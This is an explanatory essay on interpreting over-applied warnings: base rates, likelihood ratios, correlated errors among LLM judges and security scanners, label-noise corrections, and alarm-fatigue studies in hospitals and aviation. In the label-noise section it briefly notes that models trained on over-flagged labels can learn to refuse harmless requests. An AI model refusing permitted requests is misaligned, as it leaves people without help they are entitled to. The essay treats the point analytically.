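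*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that logs a million records a day. Two break-in attempts a day leave traces in about ten records each, so about 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. For an alarm to be even as likely as not to indicate an attack, it would have to be about 50,000 times as likely to go off for an attack record as for a harmless one.

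In Axelsson's calculation, if a detector catches every attack and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of attacks, that share falls to 58%. If it catches every attack but its false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. When danger is rare, reducing false alarms can make a detector's alarms much more reliable than raising its hit rate can. A detector that already catches 70% of attacks has little room to improve, while its false-positive rate can still fall many times over.

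Axelsson also calculates the chance that a record without an alarm is harmless, and it is close to 100% whatever the hit rate. An agent should be careful about crediting the detector for this, because each record was already 99.998% likely to be harmless before the detector checked it. Even if the detector were broken, a record without an alarm would still be close to 100% likely to be harmless. The ratio for a missing flag separates the detector's contribution from that of the base rate.

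### Several flags on one case

An agent that finds three alerts on the same change can multiply their ratios only if the detectors make their errors independently. This means that among safe changes, a false flag from one detector doesn't make a false flag from another more likely, and among vulnerable changes, a correct flag from one doesn't make a correct flag from another more likely. If three detectors as good as GPT-5.4 in the table met this condition, two flags would raise the chance that the change is vulnerable from 2% to about 47%, and three would raise it to about 85%.

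Running one detector three times does not satisfy this. Whatever misled it the first time is still in the code. AWS warns that additional passes "re-sample the same judgment", and that a model which can't tell a working safeguard from a broken one won't learn to by trying again. The ratio for a second flag has to come from cases that already have the first:

ratio for second flag = share of flagged dangerous cases flagged again / share of flagged safe cases flagged again

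If the scanner always repeats its verdict, a second run flags all the same changes again, vulnerable and safe alike. The ratio of the two shares is then 1, and the agent's estimate that the change is vulnerable stays at 12%. If the second run flags 95% of the vulnerable changes again and 80% of the safe ones, the ratio is about 1.2 and the estimate rises to 14%. Treating the two runs as independent would wrongly raise it to 47%.

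Copied labels are an extreme case. When ten documents have inherited "Highly Confidential" from the same analysis, all ten labels reflect one person's judgement about one file, so together they are no more informative than a single label.

Flags from different models are better evidence than reruns of the same model, but it is hard to say how much better. Echo's three models found very different things, so agreement between them may be significant, but Echo removed the false positives before comparing the lists, so its counts don't show how often the models raise the same false alarm. The AWS results give some reason to expect that they often do. AWS attributes the errors of all 12 models to the same habit of recognising a dangerous pattern and then not reasoning further, so a second model may well overlook the same safeguard as the first. Even when the flags are independent, agreement between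 models that over-flag heavily is weak evidence, because two flags with a ratio of 1.07 each have a combined ratio of only 1.15.

An agent learns more from a check that errs for different reasons than the flag does. It might run the attack against a test copy of the application, or read the network settings to see whether the route is open, because neither check depends on how suspicious the code looks.

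### Graded flags

Many issuers grade their flags, and each grade has its own likelihood ratio, which is the share of dangerous cases that get the grade divided by the share of safe cases that get it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), gave student pilots a simulated traffic display that warned of aircraft on course to come too close. One version had three alert levels. They chose how often each level would be right, so the counts illustrate the arithmetic but don't describe a real cockpit system.

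| Alert level | Real conflicts (47) | Harmless passes (36) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Maybe | 10 | 11 | 0.7 |
| No | 7 | 18 | 0.3 |

If a pilot treated "yes" and "maybe" as the same alert, that alert would have a ratio of 1.7. Separately, "yes" has a ratio almost twice as high, and "maybe" slightly lowers the odds of a conflict. In a second experiment, with a threshold that produced more false alarms, the ratio was 2.3 for "yes" and 0.9 for "maybe". So a middle grade can sound like a warning but be weak evidence against danger, because a real danger would more often have received the top grade.

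An issuer's top grade can still be informative when its lower grades are inflated. Suppose a scanner rates 75% of vulnerable changes and 80% of safe ones "high", but rates 20% of vulnerable changes and only 0.5% of safe ones "critical". A "high" rating provides almost no information, because vulnerable changes are only 0.94 times as likely as safe ones to receive it. They are 40 times as likely to be rated "critical", so that rating raises a 2% chance of vulnerability to 45%. An agent that had learned to disregard the scanner after hundreds of "high" findings would make a serious mistake if it ignored the first "critical" one.

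An agent should trust a rare top grade only if it has proved accurate, and American tornado warnings show why. The National Weather Service issues its basic warning when radar or reliable reports indicate a tornado or a developing one. Forecasters add the tag "considerable" or "catastrophic" as they grow more confident that a tornado will occur and do serious damage. *Verification and analysis of impact-based tornado warnings in the Central Region* (Obermeier and Anderson, 2015) compared the warnings with the strength of any tornado that followed. Most warnings were false alarms, including most of those with a tag.

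The tags can still be useful. Unusually damaging tornadoes are much rarer than tornadoes in general, so a tag that predicts one can be wrong most of the time and still mean that one is much more likely than usual. But Obermeier and Anderson also found that the tagged warnings had a very low hit rate. They missed most of these tornadoes, so the absence of a tag is only weak evidence of safety. With an over-applied flag, by contrast, the absence may be more informative than the presence. An agent that has stopped worrying about "high" findings should not assume that everything below "critical" is safe.

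### One issuer, several error rates

A scanner's overall precision, the share of its flags that turn out to be real, may be a poor estimate for any particular type of flag. Suppose a scanner has raised 800 flags for SQL injection, of which 8 were real, and 200 for faulty access controls, of which 60 were real. Its overall precision is 6.8%, but its precision is 1% for injection and 30% for access controls. An agent that applies the average to both will spend too much effort on injection flags and too little on access-control flags.

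Real detectors differ in this way. In a test described on DZone, security researchers ran two coding agents with older models, Claude Code (Sonnet 4) and Codex (o4-mini), on 11 open-source Python web applications. They checked more than 400 findings by hand and judged 14% of Claude Code's and 18% of Codex's to be real. But the agents were surprisingly good at finding insecure direct object references, flaws that let a user open someone else's record by changing an identifier in the request. In the security firm's report that Pellew and Raza cite, about 1 finding in 11 was real overall, but only 1 in 200 was real for the least reliable type.

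AWS found that the models did worse on samples whose safety depends on the surrounding system, where they would flag the code and ignore the network policy next to it. An agent working behind strict network rules should therefore give less weight to a flag for an attack those rules might block, and check the rules before rechecking the code.

Narrower categories fit the case better but contain fewer past flags to learn from. If a scanner has raised only four alerts of some type and all four were false, the next one could still easily be real, so the scanner's overall record is a better guide until there are more alerts of that type to judge by. Often, even a small count like this is unavailable because nobody has checked which alerts were false.

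## Estimating a labeller's error rates

Machine learning researchers often train models using labels that nobody has checked. People or programs assign these labels and get some of them wrong, and researchers call the errors label noise. Their methods for estimating label noise also apply to an issuer whose flags an agent has to interpret.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the usual assumptions about where the errors fall. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of being wrong. A more flexible assumption, class-conditional noise, allows a different rate for each true class:

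- a is the false-positive rate, for safe items wrongly flagged
- b is the miss rate (one minus the hit rate), for dangerous items left unflagged

When one of a labeller's two error rates is zero, the noise is one-sided. Over-application comes close to this, because the issuer marks many safe items as dangerous and few dangerous ones as safe. A model trained on such labels can learn to over-flag too, which is one way models come to refuse harmless requests.

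Most methods require the two error rates, a and b, to sum to less than 1, meaning that dangerous items are flagged more often than safe ones. Either rate can exceed one half as long as the sum stays below 1. With AWS's direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates sum to 93.4%, so its flags barely meet this condition.

### The correction formula

Let q be the share of similar items that the issuer flags, and p the share that are truly dangerous. The flags consist of correct ones on dangerous items and false ones on safe items:

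q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose a company's labelling software wrongly marks 40% of harmless documents as sensitive and never misses a sensitive one, so a = 0.4 and b = 0. If it labels 46% of supplier contracts sensitive, the true share is (0.46 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 10%. Out of 100 contracts, the software labels all 10 sensitive ones and 36 of the 90 harmless ones, so a labelled contract has a 10 in 46 chance of being sensitive, or about 22%.

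A document of a given type is probably sensitive only if q exceeds (1 + a − b) / 2, which is 70% here. If the software labels 65% of another type sensitive, only about 42% of all documents of that type really are.

The estimate depends heavily on a. If a were 44% instead of 40%, the estimated share of sensitive contracts would drop from 10% to under 4%, and if a were 36%, it would rise to 16%. An agent can't work out a from the flag rate alone. The software would also label 46% of contracts if it made no errors and 46% were sensitive, or if none were sensitive and it labelled 46% at random. To estimate a, an agent needs either an assumption about how the errors arise or some items that someone has checked.

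The formula also becomes unstable when the flags are barely informative. Fiedler (2026) warns of this problem for AI judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator, 1 − a − b, is 0.6 for the labelling software but only 0.066 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an error of one percentage point in its flag rate would shift the estimate of p by 15 points.

### Training on noisy labels

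An agent's developers may want to train a model to predict whether a document is truly sensitive, using only a log of over-applied labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to correct for wrong labels during training. A model normally learns by reducing a penalty for each label it gets wrong. The paper's first method changes the penalties so that, on average, they equal those the true labels would have produced.

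With a = 0.4 and b = 0, each labelled contract counts as one sensitive example. Each unlabelled contract counts as 1.67 harmless examples and minus 0.67 of a sensitive one. The 54 unlabelled contracts therefore count as 90 harmless examples and subtract 36 from the 46 labelled ones, which leaves 10 sensitive contracts, the true number.

The second method only reweights mistakes. Predicting "harmless" for a labelled contract adds 0.3 to the loss, and predicting "sensitive" for an unlabelled one adds 0.7. The expected loss is then lowest when the model predicts "sensitive" only where the chance of a label exceeds 70%, the same threshold as before.

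On one artificial dataset, the reweighting method was more than 88% accurate after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in each class, compared with about 91% with clean labels. Results on real data were mixed. With the same noise on a small benchmark called Heart, neither method exceeded 57% accuracy, hardly better than always guessing the more common class. The tests on real data also don't show how well the methods cope with an issuer that mainly over-flags, because misses in those tests were at least as common as false flags.

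The theory assumes the error rates are known. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues instead chose the settings that best predicted held-out noisy labels, and found that accuracy usually suffered little when they deliberately misstated the rates. This is reassuring for sorting documents, because a somewhat wrong threshold affects only the documents near it. It doesn't show that the correction formula is safe to use with a guessed value of *a*.

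An agent that only needs to decide which documents to check first can skip the correction. As long as a and b are the same for every type of document, the types with the highest flag rates are also the most likely to be sensitive.

### When one of the two labels is certain

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied one-sided errors in the opposite direction. In their example, every protein in a specialised database belongs there, but many that belong are missing, so a is zero and b is large. If c is the share of qualifying proteins that the database includes, the correction becomes p = q / c.

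One way to estimate c, the share of qualifying items that have labels, is to train a model to predict whether an item has a label, then average its predictions over labelled items held back from training. In a simulation where 20% of the qualifying items had labels, 20 held-back items were enough to give an estimate of 19.3%.

With over-applied flags the roles are reversed, because the absence of a flag is the certain label. If the issuer never misses a danger, every unflagged item is safe, and:

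chance that an item is safe = chance that it has no flag / (1 − a)

For the contracts this is 54% / 60%, or 90%. An agent could estimate 1 − a by training a model to predict flags and averaging the predicted chance of no flag over held-out unflagged items. This works only if those items are recognisably safe. If the agent has only contracts, and the sensitive ones look like the rest, the average is 54% instead of 60%, and the agent wrongly concludes that no contract is sensitive.

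The method also assumes that the issuer chooses completely at random which safe items to leave unflagged. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls this kind of assumption the most widely used and the most restrictive in the field. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that items whose label is certain are often the more obvious cases. An issuer that over-flags probably leaves the most plainly safe items unflagged, so estimating *a* from those items gives a value that is too low for everything else.

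### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed into a general method, finds individual labels that are probably wrong:

1. Train a model on the noisy labels, and use it to predict the labels of items it has not seen.
2. For each label, average the predicted chance of that label over the items that have it. This average is the label's threshold.
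3. Assign each item to the label whose threshold its prediction reaches. If it reaches several, choose the one with the highest predicted chance, and if it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Count the items whose assigned label differs from the given one, and scale the counts to match the totals for each given label. The resulting table yields estimates of a, b and precision.

The thresholds matter a great deal when flags are over-applied. The invented scanner flags 60% of safe changes and 90% of vulnerable ones. A model that had learned these rates perfectly would predict a flag for every change, because even a safe change is more likely to be flagged than not. Anyone who treated the model's most likely label as the truth would therefore find no false flags.

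With 10 vulnerable changes in 100, however, the threshold is 64% for "flagged" and 39% for "not flagged". A safe change has a 60% chance of being flagged, below the first threshold, and a 40% chance of not being flagged, above the second. Confident learning therefore assigns safe changes to "not flagged" and identifies all 54 false flags.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error even when the model's predictions are somewhat inaccurate. But the proof assumes class-conditional noise, and the model must be able to distinguish the two kinds of change. If it can't distinguish a safe login function from a real SQL injection, its prediction will match the scanner's false flag.

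Confident learning now has strong alternatives. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways of finding wrong labels in images and tabular data, and no method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged a model's predictions over all of its training, then measured how far the given label scored below the highest-scoring alternative. It needs only one training run, whereas confident learning usually trains several models so that each item gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

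### Several labellers

When several issuers have judged the same items, their disagreements are informative about their error rates. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of labelled video clips, applies it in four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item from the labels it received, for example by majority vote.
2. Work out each labeller's error rates as if those guesses were right.
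3. Guess the true labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the rates settle.

In the third step, each labeller in effect contributes a likelihood ratio, so a flag from a scanner that flags almost everything soon has little influence.

The method assumes that labellers' errors are independent, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes. Multiplying the ratios of several flags relies on the same assumption. Suppose two of three scanners always flag the same harmless coding pattern and the third never does. The majority vote makes the pattern look dangerous, and the method may then count the third scanner's correct results as misses.

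Recent work shows that AI labellers often share errors in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmarks, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss by converting n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

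independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56 on general comparisons of answers and 0.60 on a safety dataset, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges on each. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed on one dataset, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

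Kohli also tested better ways of combining the votes, but Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equally accurate independent one. These judges compared answers or short texts, and scanners that work in very different ways may share fewer errors. Still, an agent shouldn't rely on agreement between language models to estimate how often any of them is wrong.

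A few trusted labels can improve the method's initial estimates of error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine two AI classifiers and set the initial error rates from 400 human-checked labels. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

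### Checking a random sample

The simplest way to learn how often an issuer's flags are right is to check a random sample of them carefully. If 12 of 100 flagged items are real dangers, precision is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 20%. If 48 of 400 are real dangers, the interval narrows to about 9 to 16%. That is often precise enough, since it rules out both nearly all the flags being right and nearly all being wrong.

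The sample of flags has to be random. Flags that someone found worrying enough to investigate are probably correct more often than the rest, and an agent that sees outcomes only after an override also has a biased sample.

Checking only flagged items gives precision, but estimating a and b requires checking unflagged items too. Suppose an issuer flags 4,600 of 10,000 documents, and 12% of the flags are correct. Someone then checks 100 unflagged documents and finds nothing dangerous. That result is consistent with the issuer having missed nothing, but it would also occur about one time in 20 if 3% of the unflagged documents were dangerous.

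| | Nothing missed | 3% of unflagged are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 552 | 552 |
| Dangerous but unflagged | 0 | 162 |
| False-positive rate, a | 43% | 44% |
| Miss rate, b | 0% | 23% |
| Likelihood ratio for no flag | 0 | 0.40 |

The estimate of *a* hardly changes, but *b* could be anything from zero to almost a quarter. A missing flag rules out danger if *b* is zero, but it reduces the odds of danger by only 60% if *b* is almost a quarter. To show with similar confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 unflagged documents is dangerous, someone would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no dangerous ones.

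*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes such a check. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. On 164 checked pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so a was about 3% and b about 13%. The study used these rates to correct the model's counts over 65,704 pairs. If the model had called 10% of a group of pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a way to divide the checks between the two classes so that the final estimate is as precise as possible.

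Error rates measured on one set of items may not hold for another. Fiedler tested AI judges on two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. An agent should be equally wary of applying error rates measured on one team's code to another team's.

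Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, copes better with weak labels. It starts from a random sample of all items, flagged and unflagged:

p = dangerous share of sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in sample)

The second term adjusts for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few flagged items. The weight λ depends on how informative the flags are. If the flags carry no information, λ should be close to zero, and the estimate is then the share of dangerous items in the sample.

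### When borderline items attract the false flags

All these corrections become unreliable if the labeller's error rate varies from item to item, as it usually does. Diochnos notes that items near the boundary between two classes can look very similar yet belong to different classes, so labellers get them wrong more often.

Suppose half of the supplier contracts are short standard ones, and the other half contain many names and prices, which make them look sensitive even when they aren't. In each half, 10% of the contracts are sensitive. The software labels all the sensitive contracts, 10% of the harmless standard ones, and 70% of the harmless detailed ones. Overall, it still labels 46% of contracts and has an average a of 40%.

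| | Standard contracts | Detailed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sensitive | 19% | 73% |
| Estimate with a = 40% | below zero | 55% |
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Precision of the label | 53% | 14% |

The formula gives the right answer for all contracts together but the wrong answer for each half. The detailed contracts pass the 70% threshold, so an agent would treat them as probably sensitive when nine in ten are harmless. It would also give too little weight to labels on standard contracts, which are right more than half the time.

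*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared class-conditional noise with noise generated by a language model, producing each ten times. Class-conditional noise spread the errors evenly. The language model repeatedly mislabelled the same items, mostly ones that a classifier was also unsure about. Collecting more labels from such a source would help little, as with rerunning a scanner.

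Researchers have begun to drop the assumption that a labeller's error rates are the same for every item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) provides tests in which the noise depends on the item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method that estimates each item's difficulty as well as each labeller's ability. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) lets both error rates vary with the item but requires their sum to stay below 1 for every item. A flag that is informative on average can fail this condition on borderline items, where it may be uninformative.

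An estimate below zero, like the one for standard contracts, can reveal the problem. If a + b is below 1, a group's false-positive rate can't exceed its flag rate, so a must be at most 19% for these contracts. Chance can push an estimate slightly below zero in a small group, but a shortfall this large in a big group means the 40% doesn't apply there.

There is no such warning with the detailed contracts, because 55% is a possible answer. Someone has to check a separate random sample of these contracts to find the error. If 14 of 100 labelled contracts turn out to be sensitive, the label's precision is about 14%, and the agent can apply that figure to the next labelled contract without using the formula.

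## How people respond to too many warnings

Alarm fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, may occur because people stop noticing an alarm or because they correctly learn that it is usually wrong. Nurses aren't told a heart monitor's error rates, for example, but after hearing a few hundred of its alarms, they have usually formed an opinion of how reliable it is. Which explanation is right matters for AI agents, because they don't get tired but can learn.

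### Alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. Their monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound and the rest only put a message on a screen. Of the rhythm alarms, 88.8% were false. There were 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or one about every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear about 187 in a 12-hour shift, and spending one minute on each would take about three hours.

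The 88.8% is an average over 12,671 alarms of six types, and the types differ enormously:

| Alarm | Number | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 107 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 260 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast, abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 502 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 272 | 12% |
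| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (abnormal beats at a normal rate) | 4,361 | 224 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow, abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 40 | 3% |

A nurse who concluded that nine in ten monitor alarms are false would be right on average but badly wrong about alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which can kill within minutes.

Many of the real alarms needed no response. One patient had 334 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, each ended by an implanted device, and the other patients had 168. Guidelines recommend no drug treatment for episodes under 30 seconds, and only 12 lasted that long, so about one in 300 tachycardia alarms, true or false, called for treatment. The same guidelines never recommend treating accelerated ventricular rhythm, and none of the 4,361 alarms for it accompanied an emergency call. The manufacturer's default for this rhythm is a silent message, but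 the hospital had changed it to two beeps, and that setting produced a third of the alarms in the table.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do describe a death that made the news in 2010. The patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

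How fast fatigue grows with the number of alarms is much less certain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that good evidence is lacking and that researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and ignored alarms, but 14 reported positive ones.

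### Drug alerts

Prescribing systems record each override, so researchers can measure doctors' responses directly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Doctors and pharmacists judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by checking them against guidelines and patients' records, and approved between 29% and 100% of them. Common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

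A high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness. At one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the system graded "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3% of cases. One combination of two blood thinners caused half of all the alerts.

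But doctors don't seem to discount each type of alert by the right amount. In one study from the review, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors prescribing for outpatients overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Doctors who had learned how often each type was worth following would have overridden far fewer kidney alerts. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug events.

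Removing irrelevant alerts is the obvious remedy, but its effects are hard to measure. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which override rates fell after irrelevant alerts were removed, but that could happen without anyone paying more attention. For example, if a system issues 900 irrelevant alerts, which doctors always override, and 100 relevant ones, of which they accept half, the override rate is 95%. If the hospital switches off 800 of the irrelevant alerts, doctors override 150 of the remaining 200, or 75%, yet they still accept only 50 of the relevant ones. This saves doctors a lot of time, but it would show that their attention had recovered only if they accepted more than 50 relevant alerts.

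Most of the other evidence on reductions is no stronger:

- *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied a system that had already screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of the rest, which is high for this field, but there was no unscreened system to compare it with.
- *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* proposes switching off four alerts and refining others, which would remove 32% of the irrelevant ones. This is a projection, and nobody had yet tried it.
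- *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested instructions for intensive-care nurses instead of removing alarms. The share of alarms that nurses investigated and dealt with rose from 39% to 47%.

### Fading attention or a learned discount

In habituation, a response to a repeated signal fades even if the signal is as informative as ever. In rational discounting, people learn how often a flag is right and respond accordingly. A hospital could counter habituation by changing an alert's sound or appearance, but someone who has learned that an alert is usually wrong will respond more only if it becomes more accurate.

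Habituation implies that doctors will respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less. Ancker and colleagues tested this with the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about vaccines, screening and similar care over three and a half years. They followed six newly introduced reminders and found no such decline. But they also cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

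The number and kind of reminders predicted acceptance. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Read that way, the result fits the idea that clinicians discount such alerts, since repeating a reminder that a doctor has already considered adds almost nothing. But low acceptance probably also causes some of the repeats, because a reminder about a vaccine, for example, tends to stop once the doctor orders the vaccine and to come back if the doctor declines.

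People may discount warnings without being tired of them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts than from better ones. One explained that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

People who learn how often a flag is correct may still not respond to it sensibly. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) briefly describes experiments by Bliss (1995) in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Psychologists call this probability matching. For example, a person who believes that a quarter of the alarms are real responds to about a quarter of them.

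Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real, all of them look alike, and missing a real alarm is nine times as bad as answering a false one. If answering a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, answering every alarm does 75 units of harm and ignoring every alarm does 225. Someone who answers 25 at random catches about 6 real dangers, misses about 19 and answers about 19 false alarms, for a total of roughly 188 units. Answering is the better choice whenever an alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real, and each of these has a 25% chance. Matching the number of responses to the number of real alarms makes sense only if the person can tell which quarter to answer, for example by glancing at the patient.

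### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of trusting a warning system. People comply with it when they act on an alarm, and rely on it when they take no precautions while it is silent. Ideally, compliance should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance only on how often silence means safety. People should therefore comply little with an over-applied alarm that rarely misses a danger, but rely on it heavily when it is silent.

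*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; also published as a journal article in 2007) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the reading left its safe range. Some had no help, and the others had one of three automatic alarms. The table shows how each alarm performed over 80 trials.

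| Alarm | Failures with an alarm | Failures missed | False alarms | Silent and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

The alarm prone to false alarms had a precision of 56% and a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, but when it stayed silent, there was never any danger. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, so a rational student would have checked the gauge after every alarm and at no other time.

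The students checked the alarms before acting on them. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm, and went along with only 35% of the false alarms. But they also kept looking at the gauge while the alarm was silent, and followed the moving target worse as a result. The over-applied alarm also made them worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm. Their d′, the measure of discrimination, was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students without one.

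Misses did less damage than false alarms. Students with the miss-prone alarm acted on every true alarm, as fast as students with the perfect one. They also monitored the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

There were only about eight students per group, and each alarm made just one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used alarms that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The researchers measured each kind of trust as a shift in the criterion c, where a lower c means a greater readiness to report a threat:

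- compliance = c without any cue − c after a red cue
- reliance = c after a green cue − c without any cue

A value of zero means the cue had no effect on the student's readiness to report a threat. Compliance stayed about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, as it should. Reliance, however, depended on the red cues. Students relied on the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time but not when they were right 75% of the time, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups.

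One explanation for this pattern is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues made this difference less likely by showing students a cue on every trial and telling them each time whether they had been right. They suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting the absence of an alarm.

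This is an expensive mistake with an issuer such as GPT-5.6 Sol in AWS's benchmark, whose silence is far more informative than its flags.

People can also give a fairly good system too little weight. In the groups with the more accurate cues, students who combined the cue with their own view of the image reached a d′ of 2.39 in the last block. They would have reached 3.03 by following the cue alone.

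### Controllers, drivers and tornado warnings

Outside the laboratory, false alarms do not always make people ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning controllers at five American centres that two aircraft were about to come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to respond late or fail to respond to true ones, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

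That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the same radar tracks that the alert system uses, so they can recognize a false alert at a glance and often already know about the problem when an alert is true. Doctors who get a drug alert may have no comparable second source unless they look one up. Five centres are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

Research on drivers is mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a 2026 experiment in which people ignored sound cues about road hazards whether or not the cues were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

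About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people, other things being equal. The study did not observe whether people had taken shelter.

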